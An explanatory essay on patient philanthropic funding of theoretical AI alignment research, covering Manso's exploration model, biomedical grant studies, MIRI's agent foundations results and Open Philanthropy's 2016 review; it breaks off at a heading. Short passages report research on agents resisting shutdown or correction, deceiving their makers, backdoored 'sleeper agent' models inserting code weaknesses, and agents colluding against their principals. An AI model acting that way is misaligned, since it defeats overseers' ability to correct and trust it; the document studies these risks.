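# Long-running theoretical AI alignment research as a test of patient funding

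## Why a funder might tolerate years without results

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Developers train modern systems partly by rewarding outputs they like, but a system can earn those rewards for reasons its developers would dislike, such as having learned what its graders want to see. Most alignment researchers work experimentally, training models, testing them and trying to fix what goes wrong. A smaller group works mostly on theory, using definitions, proofs and imagined counterexamples, often about systems more capable than any that existed when the work began.

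The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that the researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021, says its researchers reject an algorithm as soon as they can think of a plausible story in which it eventually fails. This lets them go through many ideas quickly, because they can rule out most of them without building anything. They acknowledge that they may miss an approach that works only because real machine learning models have some helpful structure. ARC became known for its work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI to report what it internally represents as true rather than what a human would believe. Its staff have since looked for ways to predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure.

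The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much older. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its best-known technical work is agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research, meant as groundwork for alignment, on what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals. MIRI now describes its job as research and public outreach to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, and says its efforts so far "failed to prevent the current emergency".

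Much of the early money came from Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. In the announcement, it said it had supported AI safety since 2015 and had given over $4 billion on behalf of Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry.

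Some of this research ran for years with few fixed milestones. Patient funding is money that a funder commits for several years regardless of early results. Failure tolerance is a funder's willingness to keep paying after early attempts have failed. A funder can offer either without the other. A five-year grant is patient funding even if the funder never renews it, while renewing a one-year grant despite disappointing results shows only failure tolerance.

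### What a failed attempt can be worth

The standard economic argument for tolerating failure comes from Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (*Journal of Finance*, 2011). Manso starts from a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A person has two methods to choose from and makes one attempt per period, which either succeeds or fails. One method is familiar and has a known chance of success. The other is new, and its chance of success is unknown. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the familiar one.

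Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let the known method succeed half the time. The new method is either good, with a 90% success rate, or bad, with a 10% success rate, and the odds that it is good are only 1 in 4. Its overall chance on the first attempt is therefore

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

A good method is much more likely to succeed than a bad one, so one success raises the probability that the method is good from 1/4 to 3/4, and the chance of another success to 0.7. One failure lowers the probability that the method is good to 1/28, and the chance of success next time to about 0.13.

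Suppose a researcher tries the new method once, keeps it for good if it works and returns to the known method if it doesn't. The trial gives up 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 expected successes. Three times in ten it works, and each later period then brings 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 more expected successes, so the average gain is 0.06 per later period. Dividing 0.2 by 0.06 gives 3.3, so the trial is worthwhile only if at least four periods follow it. A researcher who can also drop the new method after a later failure does slightly better and needs only three. With just one later period, as in Manso's basic model, the new method would need a starting chance of about 0.42 to be worth trying.

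This calculation depends on how many people can use the answer. Manso points out that a team should be more willing to experiment than a lone worker, because everyone benefits from one member's discovery. If four people can adopt the new method, the expected gain from a single later period is 0.24, which is enough to cover the cost. Published research is an extreme case because anyone can copy it, which is a fair reason for a philanthropist to pay for trials that no single user would fund.

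The case for patience is just as sensitive to how much time is left. In alignment, that is disputed, and a method that arrives after the systems it was meant for has little or no time left to be useful. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now ARC's executive director, gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

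In the example, the researcher rightly abandons the new method after one failure, while the funder tolerates the failure and keeps paying the researcher. The example does not justify staying with an approach whose chances have dropped to 0.13. Real research programmes are less clear, because one disappointing year on a hard problem is much weaker evidence than one failure is here. Much of the disagreement over patient funding is about how much weaker this evidence is.

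### What changes when somebody else pays

Manso mainly studies the contract between a funder and a researcher. The funder sees results but cannot see whether the researcher tried the new method, stuck to the known one or did very little. Ordinary performance pay then discourages exploration, because the known method succeeds more often at first and a researcher who wants a bonus for early success will use it. The cheapest contract that gets the researcher to explore pays only for success in the second period. A researcher who fails and then succeeds is therefore paid more than one who succeeds and then fails.

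A funder may even do best to reward failure. With the numbers above, a first-period failure is 1.4 times as likely from a researcher who tried the new method as from one who used the known method (0.7 against 0.5), while two successes in a row are slightly less likely (0.21 against 0.25). Early failure is therefore better evidence of exploration than two successes are. Manso calls this kind of exploration radical, and shows that the best contract for encouraging it rewards early failure when safe work is tempting enough.

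The funder also has to commit in advance. Under a series of one-period contracts, paying for early success steers the researcher towards the known method, while paying for early failure encourages idleness. Manso proves that when the aim is exploration, short contracts always cost the funder more than a long-term one, and that if the new method is burdensome enough for the researcher, no series of short contracts will get them to try it.

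The model gives less support for shielding researchers from dismissal than its reputation suggests. The threat of losing funding deters idleness, but it also pushes people towards safe work. The funder should keep researchers on past the point at which it would otherwise make sense to let them go if their main temptation is safe work, but dismiss them before that point if it is idleness. It is not obvious which temptation is stronger for a theorist at MIRI or ARC. People who join such places presumably want to explore already, and if so, the case for shielding them from dismissal is weaker than it would be for, say, a biologist who could always run one more routine experiment. A funder can restore some pressure without demanding quick results by agreeing in advance on a stopping condition, which is a result or date at which a programme will end or lose its funding.

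### Evidence from working scientists

The best-known field test, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), compared two ways of paying for American biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, appoints individual scientists and lets them choose their projects. At the time, its appointments ran for five years, the first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointments got money to wind down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government funder, mostly pays for specific projects over three to five years and expects results before it renews a grant.

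Because Howard Hughes picks scientists who already stand out, Azoulay and colleagues compared its appointees with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, rather than with the average NIH grantee. They weighted the prizewinners to resemble the appointees on their earlier records and looked at how each group's output changed over time. By their estimates, appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% by citations by 96%. Appointees were also 35% more likely to publish papers that did worse than their own least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjustment for the papers' age. One would expect both more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks. The combination is harder to explain if Howard Hughes had merely spotted scientists who were about to get better at everything.

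Still, nobody assigned the appointments at random, and weighting that balances publication records cannot balance whatever a selection panel noticed in an interview. The appointments were also larger, longer and freer than NIH grants, so the comparison cannot isolate tolerance of failure as the cause. Citations also partly follow prestige. Grant reported in *The HHMI Bump* on another study that Azoulay co-authored, which found that papers published just before their authors became Howard Hughes investigators drew 12% more citations than expected, even though the appointment could not have improved papers already in print. A 12% increase looks too small to produce a near-doubling of top papers, though it would lift some papers into that group.

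In *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2011) avoided the selection problem by running a laboratory experiment in which they set the pay. Subjects whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success explored more than subjects on a fixed wage or standard performance pay, and were more likely to discover a new business strategy. This supports the mechanism, although a laboratory game is very different from a decade of mathematics.

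There is also evidence that less tolerant funders renew risky grants less often. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard project grant between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how extreme a grant's results were and how far the scientist had moved from earlier work. On every measure, the riskiest tenth of grants won renewal less often than the safest tenth, by 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points. Azoulay and Greenblatt allow that some penalty may be sensible but suspect that it is too large, partly because the riskier grants that were renewed later produced papers that patents cited more.

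In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a representative sample of American research professors how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their work. Their results should worry advocates of patient funding more than any others. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and realistic changes in a grant's design, of 15 to 30%, shifted the share choosing a given strategy by just one or two percentage points. Professors might respond differently to real money, but Myers and Tham conclude that grant design affects who seeks grants more than how recipients behave. That seems plausible for alignment theory too. A long grant with few conditions may greatly help people who already want to spend ten years on a strange problem and need an income, while doing little to make cautious researchers bolder.

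### Recognising success

Manso's model and the Howard Hughes study both assume that people can recognise success. In the model, every period ends in a clear success or failure, and the researcher's pay depends on which. Manso also shows that a funder who judges results better than the researcher does must share that judgment promptly, or the researcher cannot know whether to switch approaches. The Howard Hughes study measures success by citations, which are crude but come from many biologists who have their own experiments to run.

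In the worked example, suppose observers judge an attempt correctly only four times in five, sometimes mistaking failures for successes and successes for failures. One apparent success then raises the new method's estimated chance from 0.3 to only 0.49, still below the known method's 0.5. A single trial can no longer change what a sensible researcher does next, so it is not worth running, however many periods follow. Exploration might still be worthwhile after several trials, but even this fairly modest error rate means it takes far more work.

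Progress in theoretical alignment research is probably especially hard to judge. The field aims to make very capable AI systems behave well, but for most of its history nobody had such a system to test. It is also small, so its citations come largely from people who already share its outlook. Coefficient Giving lists poor feedback loops among the reasons philanthropic money is spent badly. When the aim is something like reducing the risk of global catastrophe, its staff rely on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons instead of formal estimates for each grant.

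Since the final goal is so hard to observe, it helps to keep apart four kinds of yield that a programme can have along the way:

- Theorems are mathematical statements with proofs. Outsiders can check them, increasingly by computer, so their truth is rarely in doubt. Their relevance to alignment often is.
- Concepts are definitions, distinctions and statements of problems. The evidence for a good one is that researchers outside the programme use it to do work they could not have done as well without it. Mere popularity is weaker evidence.
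- Trained people are researchers who learned the subject through the programme and went on to do useful work, there or elsewhere. They are easy to count, but some of them would have entered the field anyway.
- Usable methods are procedures that someone can run on an actual AI system to train, test or monitor it, and that improve on the existing alternatives. An outsider can try one and see whether it works, which makes this the yield closest to a success in Manso's sense.

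## What MIRI's agent foundations research produced

In 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI and made technical research its main work, after years spent mostly on explaining the dangers of AI, as Open Philanthropy later recounted. The plan for that research appeared a year later, with six supporting papers, in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The overview itself was the work of Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a title that MIRI gave it in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning. They named these problems, along with the problem of getting an AI to learn what its operators value:

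- Logical uncertainty. A program's code fixes its output, but someone without time to run the program can only guess at it. Which guesses are reasonable?
- Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. A system that designs a smarter successor cannot work out everything the successor will do, so it needs some other reason to trust it.
- Decision theory. To choose well, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each action open to it. A deterministic program will only ever take one of them, and it is unclear what it means to suppose that it takes another.
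- Corrigibility. An agent with a goal usually has a reason to stop people changing that goal. How could someone build one that lets its makers correct it?
- Realistic world-models. The standard mathematical models place an agent outside its environment and connect the two by a channel. A real AI is part of the world and runs on hardware that the world can alter.

### Why MIRI wanted theory first

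Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they thought people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that mattered more for making AI safe than for making it capable. They also wanted problems that nobody could safely leave to later AI systems. For example, an AI with a motive to deceive its makers could not be relied on to research how to remove that motive.

Soares and Fallenstein argued mainly that testing is not enough. They described an experiment in which a search program, asked to design an oscillator, instead used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. They argued that a smarter system would find stranger solutions, which tests could miss. They therefore wanted an account of the system's intended behavior that was precise enough to explain why a given design should work.

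Soares and Fallenstein modeled their approach on computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description gave programmers an ideal to approximate with shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find a similar description for general intelligence. They accepted that such early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought waiting was riskier because engineers might build powerful AI using methods that worked for reasons nobody understood.

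One reader commenting on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before capable machines, and expected the two to develop together. The agenda's main gamble was that the theory could come first. The capable systems that arrived were large trained networks. Nobody had designed their reasoning step by step, which makes it harder to apply a theory of how an ideal agent should reason.

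### Logical induction

MIRI's most substantial mathematical result is about logical uncertainty. Its staff called the result a major breakthrough in a July 2016 blog post, *New paper*, and published it that September.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) began with a gap in probability theory, which in effect assumes that we have already done every calculation. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This is then a mathematical truth, so in the logician's sense every other truth implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, nobody may be less sure of a conclusion than of a statement that implies it, so we would have to be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give a 7 a probability of 10%, but ordinary probability theory cannot justify that number.

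Garrabrant and colleagues treat beliefs as market prices. Every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The market opens once a day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

A trader is a program that sees the prices so far and decides each day what to buy and sell. It must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so it may take n² steps, for example, but not 2ⁿ. Its holdings may include shares in unsettled sentences, so Garrabrant and colleagues value the holdings under every combination of truth values that the statements proved so far allow. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

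Suppose the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader bought one share a day. If the prover reached the statement on day 20, the trader would have risked at most $10. Every later purchase would bring a certain profit of 50 cents.

A trader can also profit from sentences the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose the axioms imply that at least one of two sentences is true but don't determine which. Ten shares of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

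A market is called a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The criterion is a weaker form of an old argument for the laws of probability, which is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The old argument implicitly gives the bookmaker offering those bets unlimited time to calculate, but Garrabrant and colleagues limit that time.

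#### A distant digit of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of claims, one for each day, that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. They pick the positions with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute a digit by the day its claim comes up.

If the market kept pricing these claims at 20 cents, a trader could sell shares at that price and pay out a dollar on about one in ten, for an average gain of 10 cents a share. By waiting for old bets to settle before placing new ones, the trader could limit its risk while its winnings grew forever. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader could instead buy shares and gain an average of 5 cents on each. The market can therefore avoid being exploited only if its prices approach 10 cents.

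The price of each claim about a digit of pi goes to $1 or $0 once the prover has computed the digit. If the digits had a pattern that an efficient program could exploit, a trader using it would profit from a flat price of 10 cents, so prices would have to follow the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that pi's digits have no such pattern.

#### What follows from the criterion

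Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, that a computer can run it in principle and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and ten more follow from those two. This is the best argument for the work, because a definition that implies so many desired properties it wasn't designed to have is less likely to be arbitrary.

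Most of the proofs start with a market that lacks the property being proved and then describe a trader who would exploit it. If a sentence's price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must settle. If the final prices broke the laws of probability, a trader could profit from that too, so the final prices must obey those laws.

The market also has to price claims accurately before the prover settles them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program would verify a single case, but might take a million years. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the claim about the nth case, on day n, nevertheless approaches $1. They compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of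 them.

Logical inductors can also handle sentences about themselves. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. A price below 80 cents would make the sentence true and its shares a bargain, while any higher price would make it false and its shares worthless. As n grows, the price of such sentences approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

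#### How the algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a market that meets the criterion. They start with a list that eventually includes every efficient trader, and on day n their algorithm considers the first n traders. It gives each trader a series of budgets ($1, $2, $3 and so on) and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget.

The algorithm then merges all of these into one large trader, called the trading firm. Within the firm, trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of

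1 / 2^(k + b).

For instance, the third trader with a $2 budget has a weight of 1/32. With these weights, the whole firm cannot lose more than $2.

The last step is to find prices at which the firm can hardly make money. An adjustment rule raises the price of each sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell. If the firm's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade, or buys at $1 or sells for nothing, so it cannot profit. A computer can approximate these prices closely enough to limit the firm's gain on day n to 1/2ⁿ dollars, so its total gain never reaches $1.

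If some efficient trader could exploit this market, the firm would exploit it too, because the firm makes a fixed fraction of that trader's bets and can lose at most $2 on its other bets. But the firm never gains as much as $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The ban on jumps also makes a stable price possible for the self-referring sentence. No price would be stable if a trader bought the sentence at any price under 80 cents and sold it at 80 cents or more, but there is a stable price if the trader's orders shrink gradually towards zero as the price nears 80 cents.

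#### Why nobody can use it

The algorithm sets a single day's prices by trying one list of prices after another and checking each against every possible combination of truth values. One hundred unrelated sentences have about 10^30 combinations.

The guarantee is also very loose at any practical scale. The firm gains less than $1 and can lose at most $2 on its other bets, so a trader with the weight given above can make up to 3 × 2^(k + b) dollars. For the thousandth trader on the list, with a $1 budget, that limit is about 6 × 10^301 dollars. If that trader is the only one that can spot an error in the prices, the proof allows the error to last far longer than any computer will.

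Better engineering could not remove all of this limitation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give the time needed for the price of a provable sentence to get within a given distance of $1. With such a formula, a computer could decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is known to be impossible.

"Logical Induction" describes its own account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In the terms set out earlier, it is a theorem and a concept but not a usable method. The paper compares it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run, but whose basic idea of combining many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is also used in practical machine learning methods. It is reasonable to hope for a similar payoff from logical induction, though critics can object that nearly all its guarantees concern the long run,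 while anyone deploying an AI system needs to know what it will do next. Open Philanthropy's reviewers found most of the MIRI work they examined unimpressive, but they had only a presentation from which to judge logical induction.

### Trust and correction

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical statements but takes no actions, and nobody can direct its computation toward a particular question. Most of MIRI's other research problems concern agents that act, including agents that build other agents.

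The Löbian obstacle arises when one such agent has to trust another. Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove from certain axioms that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to hand over to a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions in advance, because much of the point of a smarter successor is that it will think of new ones. It therefore needs a general principle that any action the successor proves safe is safe.

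Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. If a set of axioms can prove "if this sentence has a proof, then it is true", the axioms can already prove the sentence itself. So the first AI can vouch for its successor's proof only when it could have proved the same sentence itself. It could approve a successor that used weaker axioms, but each later generation would need still weaker axioms and could prove less.

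Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in simple models. Logical induction later removed some of the difficulty by replacing proof with degrees of confidence. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor for arithmetic becomes almost certain that no proof of up to a million symbols, or of any other length a program can specify, derives a contradiction from arithmetic, although it never becomes certain that arithmetic is free of contradictions. It also roughly trusts its future beliefs, in the sense that if it supposes it will later assign a statement a probability above 95%, it now assigns that statement a probability of at least about 95%. How an agent should act on this kind of trust when it designs a successor remained open.

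Löb's theorem also led to a more encouraging result about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied players that are programs and can read each other's code. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as the mathematician Lionel Levine explains in a survey for other mathematicians (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*). If the sentence "both FairBots cooperate" has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes the sentence true. The axioms can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they prove the sentence itself. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that betrays it, provided the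 axioms prove only true statements about what the programs do.

This is also a theorem, and Levine finds it "deeply surprising". As first stated, FairBot may search for a proof without limit. Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, later showed that versions with a large enough limit on proof length also cooperate. It is still unknown how large the limit must be for a particular program, and Levine lists this among his open problems.

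Research on corrigibility has produced less mathematics, and its lasting contribution is the concept itself. Soares and Fallenstein reduced it to the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that switches itself off when someone presses a button but has no motive to cause or prevent the press. They argued that penalising deception would not be enough, because an agent could look for forms of deception that the penalty didn't cover. Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the agent's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. This solves only part of the problem, since an agent that doesn't care about the button also has no reason to keep it working.

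### Functional decision theory

When two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma, they must make the same choice. Causal decision theory, the usual theory of rational choice, still recommends betrayal. Under this theory, each copy should treat the other's choice as fixed because neither can physically affect the other. Soares and Fallenstein thought a good theory should take into account the logical link between the copies.

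Yudkowsky and Soares proposed such a theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a calculation, and chooses the output that would have the best results everywhere that calculation takes place. In Newcomb's problem, their standard example, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that always holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because the money is already in place. People who do so average $11,000, while people who take only the closed box average $990,000. Under functional decision theory, you should take only the closed box, because the predictor in effect ran your calculation when she made her prediction.

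Someone could also reach this answer by treating the choice as evidence about what is in the box. But by the same reasoning, people should give up a harmless habit merely because a gene that causes a disease also causes the habit. Functional decision theory avoids this mistake because the gene doesn't depend on the person's calculation.

MIRI's 2014 agenda had already identified the main gap in functional decision theory. Applying the theory requires supposing that a calculation gives a different answer from its actual one, and then working out what else would change, such as what would happen to the rest of arithmetic if 7 × 8 were 54. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general way to do this. Logical induction doesn't provide one either, because the price of a refuted statement falls to zero and the criterion doesn't guarantee sensible conclusions about what would follow if the statement were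 true.

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is often no fact about which calculation a physical object is carrying out, so the theory often yields no definite recommendation. He also described a choice between two boxes, Left, which is free, and Right, which costs $100. An almost perfect predictor has put a bomb in Left because she expected you to take Right, and you can see the bomb. Under functional decision theory, you should take Left, even though the bomb will kill you. The theory's defenders reply that people disposed to take Left almost never meet the bomb and otherwise save $100. The dispute is mainly about whether that is a good reason to take Left once you can see the bomb, and no calculation will settle it. Functional decision theory is best classed as a concept, since it is a clear proposal with a major gap.

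### Agents that are part of their world

In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argued that many of MIRI's research problems arise because a real agent is a small part of the world it is trying to understand. Most theories of rational action instead treat the agent like someone playing a video game, who is separate from the game, larger than anything in it and safe from damage. A real agent can't hold a full model of its world, may have to reason about copies of itself, and may contain parts that start to work against it.

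In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant sorted the difficulties facing an agent that is part of its environment into decision theory, world-models, delegation to successors, and keeping the agent's parts aligned with the whole. They proved no new theorem and left nearly every problem open, but they gave newcomers a single framework for puzzles that could look unrelated.

Garrabrant then tried to express this picture mathematically, which led in 2020 to Cartesian frames. MIRI (2020) counted them among its most interesting public work of the year. A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is something the agent might do, each column is something the environment might do, and each cell is the resulting world. The same world can be described by many tables, so the person describing it chooses where to draw the line between agent and environment. For example, the agent can be a whole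 company, or it can be one employee, with the rest of the company as part of the environment.

The framework also derives notions that older models take for granted, including observation. Suppose the columns are rain and sun, and the rows include "always carry an umbrella" and "never carry one". The agent can observe the weather if the table also has rows for "carry one only if it rains" and "carry one only if it's sunny", and not otherwise. Garrabrant proved results about how agents combine and contain one another, but the main contribution is again a concept. He left open how to make the definitions work approximately, which they would have to do for any real system, and how to treat agents that others can predict.

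Scott Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets in 2021 as a way to reason about time and causation. A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds, together with a list of features such that every combination of their values picks out exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest group of features that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's.

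This can reveal an order that ordinary causal diagrams miss. Suppose a bit A is 1 in 80% of cases, and a second bit B matches A in 70% of cases whatever A's value. Whether the bits match is then independent of A but not of B, since they match in about 90% of the cases where B is 1 and about 37% of those where B is 0. Unless this is a coincidence, the natural features are A and whether the bits match. Together these determine B, so A comes before B. A causal diagram containing only A and B could not show which came first.

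Garrabrant's central theorem is that two variables have histories that share no feature exactly when they are independent under every assignment of independent probabilities to the features. He also proved a version for when a third variable is known. These proofs make finite factored sets the more solid mathematical result of the two. He left infinite sets and efficient ways of finding the features for later work. Garrabrant and several academic co-authors developed the idea further in *Factored Space Models* (2024), which deals with variables that describe the same thing at different levels of detail.

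### Who has used the results

Some of this work appeared in academic publications, often shortened or reworked. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented logical induction to a conference on rationality and knowledge. Ben Levinstein and Soares defended functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's work on the Löbian obstacle, which used a system for machine-checked proofs, appeared at a conference on theorem proving in 2015. Publication shows that specialists found the work sound enough to print, but it doesn't show that they used it.

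Researchers outside MIRI also drew on the agenda's descriptions of problems. DeepMind researchers listed it among the many sources they built on in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. They credited those sources with defining and classifying problems, which is moderate evidence that MIRI's concepts were useful but only weak evidence that its theorems were.

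FairBot has led to the clearest line of follow-up work in mathematics. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation in the proof language Lean and automated the writing of such proofs for pairs of programs. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied programs that simulate their opponents, which some researchers consider a more robust route to cooperation than Löb's theorem. Levine thinks games between programs that can read each other's code are a natural model for AI agents that do business with each other, though he adds that such agents might also collude against the people they work for. It is much harder to prove things about a trained network than about FairBot, so these results show what is possible in principle but don't yet provide a way to make deployed agents cooperate.

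MIRI's concepts have influenced experiments with trained models more than its mathematics has. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues tested whether language models would accept changes to their goals, a property they called corrigibility. MIRI had raised this question, but the researchers didn't need its mathematics to test it.

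*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Evan Hubinger and three others, applied to machine learning the worry in *Embedded Agency* that a system's parts might pursue goals of their own. Training might produce a model with the wrong goal that behaves well only until it is safe to stop. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The experiment gave researchers a concrete example to study, though it did not show that such behaviour arises by itself. It is probably the most valuable result of this line of work outside the programme's stated goal. It is hard to say how much credit agent foundations deserves, because machine learning researchers might well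 have reached the same worry without it.

The most direct attempt to apply logical induction to trained models is recent and small. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) treated the probabilities that language models give to related statements as prices, and looked for bets that would profit whichever statements were true. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, such bets made up to 0.15 per unit staked. For example, if a model gave a statement a probability of 70% and its denial 60%, a trader could make that much by selling half a share of each.

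Dragonevskiy then trained models against these traders. The profit traders could make from statements and their denials fell about a hundredfold, but half of the runs produced models whose probabilities were uninformative. Adding a term that rewarded accurate confidence fixed this without reducing the models' accuracy on the task. The largest model still met the test partly by becoming almost certain of most of its answers, whether or not that certainty was justified, and the training did nothing to stop models from stating falsehoods.

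Anyone can run this method, but MIRI's contribution to it is limited. Dragonevskiy borrowed logical induction's idea of restricting what traders can compute. The traders are far simpler than those of Garrabrant and colleagues, since each bets on only a few statements at once. The way of measuring their profit comes from earlier work in statistics.

MIRI itself worked to connect its research with machine learning. From July 2016 it planned to spend about half of its research time on a new machine learning agenda, and in 2017 it began another line of research that it mostly kept private. By 2020 it was warning that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, so outsiders can judge only the part it chose to publish.

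## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI and its renewals, 2016 to 2020

Open Philanthropy's staff had doubts about MIRI long before they gave it money. Holden Karnofsky, later Open Philanthropy's executive director, published a critique of it in 2012, and more public exchanges followed in 2013 and 2014, as MIRI (2016) recounted. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had made reducing the risks of advanced AI one of its main causes, and MIRI was one of the few organisations that worked only on those risks. The staff had to decide whether agent foundations research was worth funding.

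### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It wanted a selection that favoured newer staff, partly to see what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, since Christiano was one of its technical advisers and might have collaborated on MIRI's older work. MIRI sent five results:

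- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on the Löbian obstacle. They got a theorem prover to reason about a copy of its own logic, as a step towards programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs. Each extra level of checking needs a stronger axiom about infinite sets.
- *Inductive Coherence*, a way to give probabilities to unproved statements while respecting the logical relations between them. For example, the probabilities of two statements that exclude each other add up to at most 1.
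- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, a way to learn patterns when the right answers arrive later and later, as they would for a series of ever-longer computations.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on what it means to approximate an answer that is too costly to compute.
- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Christiano and the other technical advisers, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Chris Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, divided the four papers among themselves, with two advisers reviewing each paper. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. It struggled to find anyone with the right background for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, so only one outsider reviewed it. No outsider saw the logical induction work, because MIRI had asked for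 secrecy. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, heard a presentation of it and wrote their own reviews.

The outsiders mainly judged how new, difficult and well argued the results were, while the advisers concentrated on whether such results would make AI safer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, much of it talking with MIRI's staff. At the end, he, Karnofsky, the lead investigator Nick Beckstead and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

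### What the reviewers found

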